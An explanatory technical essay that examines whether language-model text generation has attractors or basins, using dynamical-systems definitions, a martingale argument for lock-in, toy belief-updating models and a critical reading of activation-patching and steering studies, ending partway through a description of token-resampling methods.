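# Testing for attractors in transformer text generation by causal intervention

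## How a transformer generates text, and what an attractor would be

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the first few tokens often determine what the rest of the text will say. Some researchers explain this with attractors, a concept from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time under a rule. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns after a small disturbance. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, attractors would be regions of the model's internal state that draw the text in and hold it there. Testing this idea requires defining the state of a transformer while it writes and what would count as a return.

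### One step of generation

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) collected 61 prompts that might lead a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to make false statements. One is "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The right continuation is Naypyidaw, and a plausible wrong one is Yangon, the former capital and still the largest city.

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 layers. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the vectors of all positions after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes

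$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell}),$$

so each layer adds something to what it receives. The vector for one token position at one layer is a hidden state. Many papers call it a residual stream activation, after the running sum that the layers build up.

Inside $f^{\ell}$, only attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the values. Later positions therefore have no influence on earlier ones.

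After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position (the one for "called") by a matrix to get one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits $z_i$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The user sets the temperature, $\tau$. A toy example in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If these are the logits for the first tokens of Naypyidaw, Yangon and Mandalay, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At 0.5 they sharpen to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46 for the top token at temperatures 0.5 and 2, but the formula does not give those values.) As $\tau$ goes to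 zero, the model always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

The program then draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, about one run in four would write Yangon, even though the hidden states before the draw are the same in every run. The program appends the drawn token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next step. A continuation, or rollout, is the text that a model samples from a given prefix to the end. If one samples many continuations from the same prefix, the shares that end in each answer form the outcome distribution of that prefix.

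Because no position depends on later ones, the keys and values of old tokens never change. The model can keep them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of running the whole text through all the layers again at each step. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the two phases that result. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then processes one new token per step and appends that token's key and value at every layer. Krishnamurthy writes the step as $S_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(S_t, x_{t+1})$, where $S_t$ is the cache, $x_{t+1}$ the sampled token and $\mathcal{T}$ a deterministic function.

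Token sampling is the only source of randomness in generation. If two undisturbed runs of the same model have the same text so far, they also have the same cache, up to rounding error, regardless of how probable each sampled token was. The hidden states contain no information about earlier decisions that the text does not already determine. Only an outside intervention can make the hidden states differ between runs with the same text.

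### Depth and token time

"Dynamics" here can mean how a single token's hidden state changes from layer to layer within one forward pass, or how the newest token's hidden state at a fixed layer changes as the text grows. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls these vertical and horizontal trajectories. Plainer names are depth and token time.

Attractors belong to systems that apply the same rule repeatedly, and a transformer's layers do not fit that description well. Each layer has its own weights, so a forward pass applies 28 different maps once each. The pass is also short, with between 6 and about 100 layers in practice, and Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, concludes that long-run notions such as the attractor need finite-time substitutes when applied across layers. One can still test whether a push at layer 5 has shrunk by layer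 20. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved hidden states to other points of a two-dimensional projection and reported "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers". Their result concerns how the network processes one fixed piece of text, so it does not establish whether generated text that has started toward Yangon will stay there.

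Simplified theory is a poor guide to how token vectors change across the layers of a trained model. In idealised attention models, the vectors cluster as depth grows, and in the simplest cases they converge to a single point. Farid measured how closely the vectors' directions agree in GPT-2, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

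A few architectures are designed to have a literal attractor in depth. The "Attractor Models" presented in *Solve the Loop* (2026), for example, apply one module repeatedly until its output stops changing, and only then compute the next-token probabilities.

Token time is a better candidate, since every step uses the same weights. But the hidden state of the newest token does not determine what comes next, because the next step also reads the keys and values of every earlier token. The full state is the whole prefix, or equivalently the cache, and it grows with each step. For a text of 128,000 tokens in Llama-3-70B, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache at about 42 GB. At two bytes per number, that is about 21 billion numbers, compared with 8,192 in one hidden state of the same model.

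### Attractor, basin and boundary in one dimension

The standard small example is a single number $x$ that changes at the rate

$$x' = x - x^3.$$

The system $dx/dt = x - x^3$ stands still where $x - x^3 = 0$, at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The slope of the right-hand side, $1 - 3x^2$, determines which of these points are stable. At $x = \pm 1$ the slope is $-2$, so small deviations shrink and both points are attractors. At $x = 0$ the slope is $+1$, so small deviations grow and the point is unstable. Every positive starting value converges to $1$ and every negative one to $-1$. These two sets of starting values are the attractors' basins, and $0$ is the boundary between them.

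Now let the system rest at $1$ and push it. The table follows three pushes, using the exact solution of the equation.

| Value just after the push | time 1 | time 2 | time 3 | time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.596 | 0.896 | 0.984 |
| −0.1 | −0.264 | −0.596 | −0.896 | −0.984 |

The first push is small, and the system has almost returned after two units of time. The second and third pushes are nearly the same size, but the system recovers from the push of 0.9, while the push of 1.1 sends it to the other attractor, where it stays without further intervention. A system with the rule $x' = 0$ has no attractor in the sense used here, because nothing brings it back after a push. If a push moves it from $1$ to $0.8$, it stays at $0.8$ forever.

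Mathematicians define "attractor" in different ways. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, noted that there was no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed one based on where most starting points probably end up. In the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a point is in the basin of a set $A$ if, for every neighbourhood of $A$, the point's path eventually stays inside that neighbourhood. For $A$ to count as attracting in these notes, the map must also carry $A$ onto itself and $A$ must be stable. Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, adapted the definition to systems under slight random disturbance, which is a closer fit for language models.

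### What the terms mean when the state grows and the model samples

None of these definitions applies to text unchanged, because the state only grows and so can never return to an earlier value. Farid therefore treats statements about attractors in token time as statements about a projection of the state onto recent tokens. In practice, an experimenter has to choose a summary, such as the outcome distribution or the newest hidden state at one layer. "Return" then means that after a disturbance, the summary goes back into the range seen in undisturbed runs.

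Akarlar summarizes the model's state by its hidden state at one layer, and writes the dynamics as a map $F$ from the space of these hidden states to itself, applied once per generation step. An ordinary transformer has no such exact map, because two runs may have the same newest vector but different caches, and their next hidden states may then differ. $F$ could still be a good approximation, but that would have to be shown for the model and prompts in question.

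The second problem is that generation is random, so a prefix has a distribution of destinations, unlike a starting point in the one-dimensional example, which has only one. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps at a time. In the main setting, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time. A basin therefore has to be defined by probability, for example as the set of prefixes from which at least 95% of continuations reach a given outcome and keep it for the next 200 tokens. The experimenter chooses both numbers in advance. The boundary between two basins is then the set of prefixes from which their outcomes are about equally likely.

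Strictly speaking, separate basins do not exist under plain sampling. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The chain passes through each prefix shorter than the window at most once. Once the window is full and old tokens start to drop out, the chain can get from any full window to any other, because softmax gives every token some probability. The chain therefore has a single long-run distribution that does not depend on the prompt, so text that starts from Naypyidaw will eventually have the same statistics as text that starts from Yangon.

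Reaching the long-run distribution can take a very long time, though. Zekri and colleagues' toy model, with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, reached it in 30 steps at temperature 2 and in 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. Real answers stop after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, usually well before the window fills. Greedy decoding, and sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens, also set some probabilities to zero, so the argument doesn't apply to them without changes. We can sensibly look for metastability, which means that the text stays near one outcome for much longer than it took to get there, although chance could in principle dislodge it. Similarly, in physics, random kicks will eventually throw a particle out of a well, but this takes longer if the well is deeper.

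The rule for what stays in the context is also part of the system, so results depend on it as well as on the model. When Kaplanski kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of the loops ended outside their original group after an injection of 400 tokens. With the full history kept, about half did.

### Four claims of rising strength

Papers that describe attractors in text generation may be making any of four claims, and they often present evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

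1. Early tokens affect later text. The outcome distribution after "Naypyidaw" differs from the one after "Yangon". A model that conditions on its own output can hardly fail to satisfy this.
2. The outcome locks in. From some position onward the outcome distribution is concentrated on one outcome and stays so. The word lock-in is silent about the cause, which may be as simple as the answer already standing in the text.
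3. A disturbed state returns. Someone changes the state slightly, leaves the change in place, and over the following tokens the chosen summary goes back to where it was.
4. Separate basins exist, with a boundary that the text can cross. From the same prompt there are at least two outcomes that each recover from small disturbances, and a disturbance above some size sends the text from one to the other, where it remains after the disturbance has ended.

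The rule $x' = 0$ satisfies the first two claims but not the third, so the third is the first claim that justifies the word attractor. Published views also disagree about the third claim. Akarlar proposes two basins, one for correct and one for hallucinated text, and so makes the fourth claim. Krishnamurthy argues that attention and residual connections pass small deviations along roughly unchanged, so that a false start continues to drift "without encountering a strong restoring force". Jaca and colleagues report that nearby trajectories separate in sudden jumps while remaining within bounds, as in a chaotic system. A small disturbance should therefore fade on Akarlar's view, persist on Krishnamurthy's and grow on Jaca's. A chaotic system can still have an attractor, since trajectories can be drawn into a bounded region and separate within it, but such a region would not hold the text to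 one answer. After reviewing some 200 papers, Farid classes repetition loops in token time as measured and basins in token time as still a conjecture.

### Intervention and patching

Observation alone cannot decide between these views. For example, the layer 20 hidden states of the Yangon runs would lie well apart from those of the Naypyidaw runs whichever view is right, because the runs contain different words. To intervene is to set part of the system to a chosen value, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the run continue. One can intervene on the text, by replacing a token, or on the hidden states.

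Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run, the recipient, with the state saved from another run, the donor. If the recipient's output then shifts toward the donor's, the donor's state carried some of the information that distinguishes the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", where the patched output is typically somewhere between the two original outputs. *PatchLens* (2026) contrasts the method with tools that only read a hidden state.

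Both of those accounts concern the output right after the patch. Akarlar takes the donor and recipient from the same prompt and lets the model keep generating, so the patched position leaves altered keys and values in the cache at the layers above the patch. If the recipient had already written Yangon, its text still contains Yangon while part of its cache now comes from a run that wrote Naypyidaw, a combination that ordinary generation never produces. Even a clean switch to the donor's answer would not establish a basin. Any system whose future depends on its state will tend to follow the donor once enough of that state has been replaced. This is true even of the system $x' = 0$, which stays wherever it is put.

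## Why lock-in alone does not show an attractor

Every model that samples its text locks in sooner or later, even one with random weights. This follows from a short argument in probability theory, which assumes only that the finished text determines the outcome. Lock-in alone therefore does not show an attractor, though it is the observation that most often leads people to propose one.

### The probability of an outcome must end at 0 or 1

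Take an outcome that anyone can read off the finished text, such as "the text ends by giving Naypyidaw as the capital". Let $q(s)$ be the probability that a continuation of the prefix $s$ ends this way under the sampling rule in use. Every continuation starts with some next token $v$, so

$$q(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid s)\, q(sv),$$

where $sv$ is the prefix with $v$ appended. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying language models, proves the bookkeeping behind this step: a prefix is exactly as probable as all its one-token extensions together, and a maximum length guarantees that every text ends.

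In the Myanmar example, the first-token probabilities are 0.66 for Naypyidaw, 0.24 for Yangon and 0.10 for Mandalay. Suppose the text ends with Naypyidaw 95% of the time when the first token is Naypyidaw, 5% when it is Yangon (the model sometimes corrects itself) and 2% when it is Mandalay. Before the draw, $q$ is then $0.66 \times 0.95 + 0.24 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.02$, or 0.64. The draw moves $q$ up to 0.95 or down to 0.05 or 0.02, and these moves, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

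A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (2026) gives the general construction, known as Doob's martingale, which tracks the expected value of any quantity that will be known at the end, given the history so far. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) proves the same property for the probability that a partial text will end up satisfying a constraint. The paper studies masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes. But its proof requires only that the next state depends on the present one, which also holds for a prefix in an ordinary transformer. The paper calls $q$ the committor, a term from the study of transitions in physical systems.

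If the finished text determines the outcome, $q$ must be 0 or 1 by the last token, so lock-in is certain. For example, if the weights are random and the outcome is "the text contains an even number of commas", $q$ will stay near 0.5 for most of the text and jump to 0 or 1 at the end. If the text does not determine the outcome, as when a judge model labels the same text differently on different occasions, $q$ can end anywhere between 0 and 1.

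Mathematically, lock-in can come early or late. The final value of $q$ has variance $q_0(1-q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the starting value, and the expected squared changes in $q$ must sum to this variance. From a start of 0.5, the total is 0.25. A single token can account for all of it by moving $q$ to 0 or 1, or $q$ can move in steps of 0.05 for about a hundred tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that the total can be divided among tokens in any way, so the timing is an empirical property of the model and the task. A forking point is a position that accounts for a large share of the total. Finding one shows where the text settles the outcome, but not what would happen if someone then disturbed the text.

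Persistence does not require a restoring force either. Suppose $q$ has reached 0.95. Then 5% of runs from this point will end in the other outcome. At least half of the runs in which $q$ later falls to 0.5 or below must end in that outcome, so these runs make up at most 10% of the total. *Just on Time* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to decide when a diffusion model can stop revising a token. The chance that the leading candidate loses its lead shrinks in inverse proportion to the confidence threshold, provided that the model's predictions match the true conditional probabilities. Here the condition holds automatically, because $q$ is defined by the model's own sampling.

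### Selected runs and greedy paths

The averaging property holds over all runs from a prefix. If we keep only the runs that ended with Naypyidaw, the average of $q$ climbs to 1, which can look like the effect of an attractor. This would happen in any model, because the selection removes the runs in which $q$ fell to 0.

An experimenter can select where to stop each run by any rule that uses only the text so far, and the average of $q$ at the stopping points will still equal $q_0$, as long as runs have a maximum length. This follows from Doob's optional stopping theorem. For example, if $q$ starts at 0.5 and each run stops when $q$ reaches 0.9, at most 56% of runs can reach 0.9, since 0.5/0.9 is about 0.56. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to language models in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* and point out that the limit on output length satisfies its condition. Their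 martingale is a different quantity, the accumulated gap between the tokens drawn and the model's probabilities for them. They checked its predicted size in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, by default at temperature 1 and without cutting off unlikely tokens.

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the prompt determines the whole text, and $q$ under the greedy rule is 0 or 1 from the start. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that restarting the model from the middle of a greedy path reproduces the rest of that path, so a constant answer along the path is no evidence that the model committed early.

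A subtler mistake is to generate the text greedily and then estimate $q$ by sampling from points along it. In the Myanmar example, the greedy path always takes Naypyidaw, so $q$ rises from 0.64 to 0.95 every time, and there are no runs with a falling $q$ to balance the rise. The steady rise comes from repeatedly choosing the top token. A milder form of the same problem arises when an experimenter generates the text at one temperature and samples the continuations at another.

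### Two topics and no restoring force

A toy example shows how much apparent attraction can come from ordinary inference. Each text has topic A or topic B, with prior odds of 1:1. A text on topic A consists of 90% A tokens and 10% B tokens, and these proportions are reversed for topic B. The model infers the topic from the tokens so far by Bayes' rule and samples the next token accordingly. Each A token multiplies the odds of topic A by 9, and each B token divides them by 9. In a long text, the more common token shows which topic the model settled on.

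After three A tokens the odds are $9^3$, or 729:1. Now someone inserts B tokens and lets the model continue.

| B tokens inserted after AAA | Odds of topic A | Continuations that turn to topic B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729:1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 81:1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 9:1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1:9 | 90% |
| 5 | 1:81 | 98.8% |

The model's entire state is a running count, and nothing in it pushes the count back after a disturbance. Its results still look as if the text sat in a basin with a boundary three tokens away, because one contrary token hardly ever changes the topic and five nearly always do. Commitment also seems to deepen over time, since a single inserted B flips half of the continuations after one A token, 10% after two and 1.2% after three.

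An inserted B lowers the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, by $\ln 9$, or 2.20. If a disturbed and an undisturbed copy of the text then receive the same later tokens, each token changes the log-odds of both copies by the same amount. The gap between them therefore stays at 2.20, no matter which tokens follow or how many. If the text were in an attractor, the gap would shrink.

For comparison, a second rule replaces the count with an update that has a restoring force. At each token, the new log-odds are $4\tanh(L/2)$ plus the token's evidence, where $L$ is the old value and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to $1$. Without new evidence, this rule has stable points at 3.83 and $-3.83$ and an unstable one at 0, like the one-dimensional example in the previous section. A third rule halves the old log-odds at each step, so the effect of earlier evidence fades. In the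 table, two copies of each rule start at 3.83. One copy is lowered by 2.20, and both then receive neutral tokens, which are equally likely under both topics. Each cell gives the log-odds of the disturbed copy, then those of the undisturbed one.

| Rule | Just after the push | 1 token later | 2 tokens later | 3 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 1.63 / 3.83 | 1.63 / 3.83 | 1.63 / 3.83 | 1.63 / 3.83 |
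| Forgetting | 1.63 / 3.83 | 0.82 / 1.92 | 0.41 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.48 |
| Two attractors | 1.63 / 3.83 | 2.69 / 3.83 | 3.49 / 3.83 | 3.76 / 3.83 |

The gap shrinks under the last two rules, but under forgetting it shrinks because both copies lose the topic. A shrinking gap is therefore evidence for an attractor only if the undisturbed copy keeps its topic.

Several natural measurements would hide the persistent gap in the evidence-only model. If the later tokens are sampled freely, most are A tokens, and the disturbed copy typically returns to 729:1 within a token or two. This looks like recovery, but the undisturbed copy's odds have meanwhile risen by about the same factor. Comparing probabilities also hides the gap, because they flatten out near 1. Right after the insertion, the probability of topic A is 98.8% in the disturbed copy and 99.9% in the undisturbed one, a difference of about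 one percentage point. After two more A tokens, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the gap in log-odds is still 2.20.

The outcome probability $q$ remains a martingale after an insertion, so its average over freely sampled continuations stays at the value it had just after the insertion. This is true even in a model with attractors, because $q$ already includes the chance of a later recovery. In such a model, a small push hardly lowers $q$ at all. The outcome distribution is thus a good measure of whether a push flips the text, but a poor measure of whether the state returns. To test for a return, an experimenter needs a quantity that describes the present state, such as the current log-odds of the topic or the newest hidden state.

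### Belief updating in real models

Evidence that adds up smoothly can also produce sudden changes in behaviour. If the toy model starts with odds of 1000 to 1 against topic A and then receives only A tokens, the probability of topic A rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, 7.5%, 42%, 87% and 98%. Most of the change happens within two tokens, although each token adds the same amount of evidence.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that real models follow much the same curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers matched a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its hidden states at one layer. The vector was the difference between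 the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of texts, and they varied its strength $m$. Their formula for the log-odds of a persona-matching answer after $N$ examples is

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $a$ measures how strongly steering acts, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the evidence grows. Examples and steering simply add up, and the formula contains no restoring term. It gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

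$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the made-up values $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=2$, the crossover comes at 16 examples without steering, at about 7 with $m=1$ and at about 28 with $m=-1$. In real data, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personas. The predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The fit was similarly close for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the crossover correlation for Qwen was lower, at 0.91.

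The formula has limits. Under very strong steering, the answers drifted towards 50:50, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many contexts, which could hide jumps in individual ones. They also supplied all the examples themselves and measured a single answer token, so they did not test how a model behaves as its own text accumulates. But their results show that additive evidence also produces a sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour, with a predictable boundary, which removes one common argument for basins.

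Their derivation also complicates the toy model's prediction. It multiplies the number of matching examples minus the number of contrary ones by $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$. Replacing one matching example with a contrary one therefore lowers the log-odds by $2\gamma N^{-\alpha}$, and this gap shrinks as more examples follow. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it halves between $N=16$ and $N=64$. Belief updating can therefore produce a fading gap too, although this is an extrapolation from the formula, since none of their contexts contained a contrary example. The gap would shrink by a smaller fraction at each step, while the log-odds of both copies kept rising. Near an attractor, the gap should shrink by a roughly constant factor per step, and the disturbed copy should return to a level that the undisturbed copy holds.

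### What the rival explanations predict

Lock-in has several possible explanations other than an attractor. The model may be conditioning on the text so far, as in the toy model. The prompt may determine the outcome before the model writes anything. The hidden states may contain a plan that the visible tokens only reflect. Or the lock-in may be an artefact of the rule that labels the texts. For example, a rule that checks whether the word "Yangon" appears anywhere in the text will keep giving the same label once the word is there, even if the next sentence corrects it.

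The explanations predict different results from three interventions: replacing a token, patching in a hidden state from a run that ended differently, and slightly disturbing a hidden state.

| Explanation | Swap a token | Swap a state | Disturb a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the text | Shifts the outcome by as much as the token is worth as evidence. The shift in log-odds lasts or fades slowly | Shifts the outcome in part, because the rest of the text still counts | No active return. New text may dilute the effect |
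| Outcome set by the prompt | Little effect. The text comes back to the same outcome | Little effect if both runs share the prompt. States from another prompt can change the outcome | The text comes back, even after large disturbances |
| Hidden plan | Little effect if the plan survives. The text may contradict the swapped token | The outcome follows the donor, although the visible text is unchanged | Matters only if it alters the plan. No return expected |
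| Attractor | Small changes wear off. Large ones flip the outcome for good | Past a boundary, the run moves on by itself to states typical of the donor's outcome | Small disturbances shrink and the old level returns. Larger ones lead to the other outcome |
| Labelling artefact | The label flips whenever the swap touches words that the rule reads | The effect disappears under an independent label | The result depends on the labelling rule |

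Flip rates after token swaps cannot distinguish the first explanation from the fourth, because the toy model also reproduces the resistance, the threshold and the lasting flip. An outcome set by the prompt is also easy to confuse with an attractor, because the text recovers from small disturbances in both cases. Only a large disturbance can distinguish them, because it permanently flips the outcome if there are two basins.

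A hidden plan would have to be something that the model computes from the text, stores in the cache and reads again later. It could not be a secret random choice, because the text determines the hidden states when there is no outside intervention. Zhang and colleagues found a pattern that would fit such a plan. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and required a five-line response with the verdict at the end. At every position, they computed the log-odds that the model would continue with a "yes" verdict rather than a "no" verdict. Across this task and three variants, the log-odds settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens, on average, before the answer became visible.

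But the four numbers are in the prompt, and the model got every one of these sums right, so the result can be explained equally well by the prompt determining the answer. In a variant that asked the model to compare two sums, it was right only 84% of the time, and the log-odds also settled early on wrong answers. They track what the model will write, whether or not it is correct. Steering along this quantity shifted the log-odds but did not reliably flip the written answer. The push may have been too small to outweigh the rest of the text, so a failed flip is not evidence of a basin either.

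### What probes, clusters and diverging trajectories can show

Much of the evidence for attractors comes from observation alone. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the outcome from hidden states, or they show that the states of two kinds of text form separate clusters or move apart over time. The toy model shows the same patterns. The sign of its log-odds identifies the topic correctly 97% of the time after three tokens and 99% after five. The log-odds of the two kinds of text move steadily apart in opposite directions.

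*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) makes the most explicit case for basins from this kind of evidence. It defines a reference state for each layer as the average hidden state over about 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as "The" or "Hello". A hallucination basin is a ball around that reference state that meets two conditions: states that enter it stay in it at later layers, and all states inside it lead to the same output distribution. The paper proposes that a model hallucinates when its state collapses to a default that does not depend on the question.

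These basins describe how states change across layers, not across generated tokens, and the trapping theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It assumes that every layer in a block brings states closer to the reference state by some factor below 1, and concludes that states in the ball stay there. A second theorem is meant to establish this contraction. Its proof derives the factor $L_{LN}(1 + L_A + L_F)$, where the three constants limit how much normalisation, attention and the feed-forward part of a layer can stretch differences. The proof assumes that $L_{LN}$ is below 1 and infers that a suitable radius brings the whole product below 1, which does not follow. If $L_{LN}$ is 0.9 and the other two constants add up to 0.5, the factor is 1.35, and a smaller ball need not bring it below 1.

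The measurements concern separability and use a different centre. Cherukuri and Varshney averaged the hidden states of factual and hallucinated examples separately, then scored new examples by their distance to the two centroids. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random hallucinated example scores as more hallucinated than a random factual one. Chance is 0.5. The number in brackets is the layer where this area is largest.

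| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 1.000 (1) | 1.000 (3) | 1.000 (3) | 0.912 (26) | – | – |
| HaluEval (questions) | 0.983 (3) | 0.986 (3) | 0.984 (24) | 0.727 (14) | 0.571 (0) | 0.704 (24) |
| FEVER (claims) | 0.670 (8) | 0.702 (12) | 0.728 (18) | 0.515 (14) | – | – |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.681 (10) | 0.669 (21) | 0.663 (18) | 0.508 (20) | – | – |
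| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.741 (12) | 0.771 (12) | 0.738 (21) | 0.607 (14) | 0.944 (25) | 0.939 (17) |

The paper also records whether each row has a basin, and the rows marked yes are exactly those where this score and a second, distance-based score both exceed 0.7. In practice, "basin" here means that the two classes are separable. The theory predicts clear basins for questions with a single right answer and overlapping ones for misconceptions. The four smaller models mostly fit this prediction. The two larger models, tested on only 1,000 examples per task, show the opposite.

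The perfect scores are the least convincing part of the evidence because they occur after only one to three layers, when the model has done little of the processing that could draw a state into a basin. Perfect separation that early suggests that the two classes differ in their input. The prompt templates in the appendix also suggest this, since those for MuSiQue and HaluEval questions contain a slot for the answer, and the labels come from the datasets' own annotations. If the hidden states came from templates with the answers filled in, the classifier could have picked up differences in wording or length. The paper also describes the states as coming from the model's own decoding, and it does not explain how to reconcile the two descriptions.

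Cherukuri and Varshney go beyond observation with a test that pushes factual states towards the hallucination centroid. In the main text, they mix a factual state $h$ with the centroid $\mu$ in the proportions $1-s$ and $s$, and ask a logistic classifier how likely the mixture is to be a hallucination. They trained that classifier on the same two classes. Its log-odds are a linear function of the state, $w \cdot h + b$, so for the mixture they equal

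$$(1-s)(w \cdot h + b) + s\,(w \cdot \mu + b).$$

The score must rise with $s$ whenever the centroid scores higher than the starting state, even if the language model is switched off. This version of the test is therefore circular.

The appendix also describes a real intervention. The experimenters added the steering vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer during generation, so that all later computation could respond to it. They compared the result with two sensible controls, a push in a random direction and a push in a direction orthogonal to the vector. According to the paper, pushing towards the centroid raised the probability of hallucination more than either control.

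The way this result was measured weakens it. According to the notes to the tables of settings, the hallucination probabilities come from the same classifier, applied to the hidden state of the last token, and the steered runs used five prompts. Each layer adds to what it receives, so much of the injected vector is still present in later hidden states, and the classifier can detect it even if the model writes the same text it would have written without it. The controls do not rule this out, because in a space of some 2,000 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. A random push would therefore barely change the score, whatever it did to the text. The effect is also reported as a ratio, and a tenfold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 10%.

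An independent check of the written answers could show that the direction affects what the model says. The direction would then be comparable to the steering vectors of Bigelow and colleagues, which change behaviour by a constant shift in log-odds. To find a basin, the experimenters would also have to push the state only partway to the centroid, stop, and see whether it continues there by itself. The protocol in the appendix does not describe this step.

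## Changing the tokens by resampling and forcing

Tokens are the easiest part of a language model's state to change. An experimenter can replace one, let the model continue, and read the outcome from the new text, without access to weights or hidden states. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) made this a systematic procedure in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, and later work has kept most of it.

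### From a base text to an outcome curve

The experimenter first chooses prompts that lead to more than one outcome. A few hundred complete responses per prompt are enough to identify them, and *Forking Paths* used 300. If 99% of a prompt's responses reach the same outcome, there is little change in the outcome probability to find, because that probability is a martingale and its expected squared changes can add up to only about 0.01.

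Next, the experimenter fixes a base text $x^*$, a complete response to the prompt, usually generated by greedy decoding. The program stores the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens at every position.

The program intervenes at each position $t$ by cutting the base text off just before $t$, appending a token $w$, and sampling $S$ continuations. It does this for every likely token, including the base text's own token $w^*$. The model writes everything after $t$ afresh, so this differs from editing a word in a finished text. *Forking Paths* tried up to ten tokens per position, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations for each.

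Finally, the experimenter labels each continuation with its outcome. In *Forking Paths*, a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answers. The label is a vector $R$ with a 1 for the answer reached and a 0 for every other answer. Averaging the labels gives the outcome distribution of one branch:

$$o_{t,w} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R\big(x^*_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t}\big).$$

Here $x^*_{<t}$ is the base text before position $t$, and $x^{(s)}_{>t}$ is the $s$-th continuation. Weighting the branches by how likely the model is to take them gives the outcome distribution of the prefix:

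$$o_t = \sum_w \tilde p_w\, o_{t,w},$$

where $\tilde p_w$ is the model's probability for $w$, rescaled so that the tokens above the cut-off sum to 1. So $o_{t,w}$ describes what happens if the next token is $w$, and $o_t$ describes what happens if the model chooses for itself.

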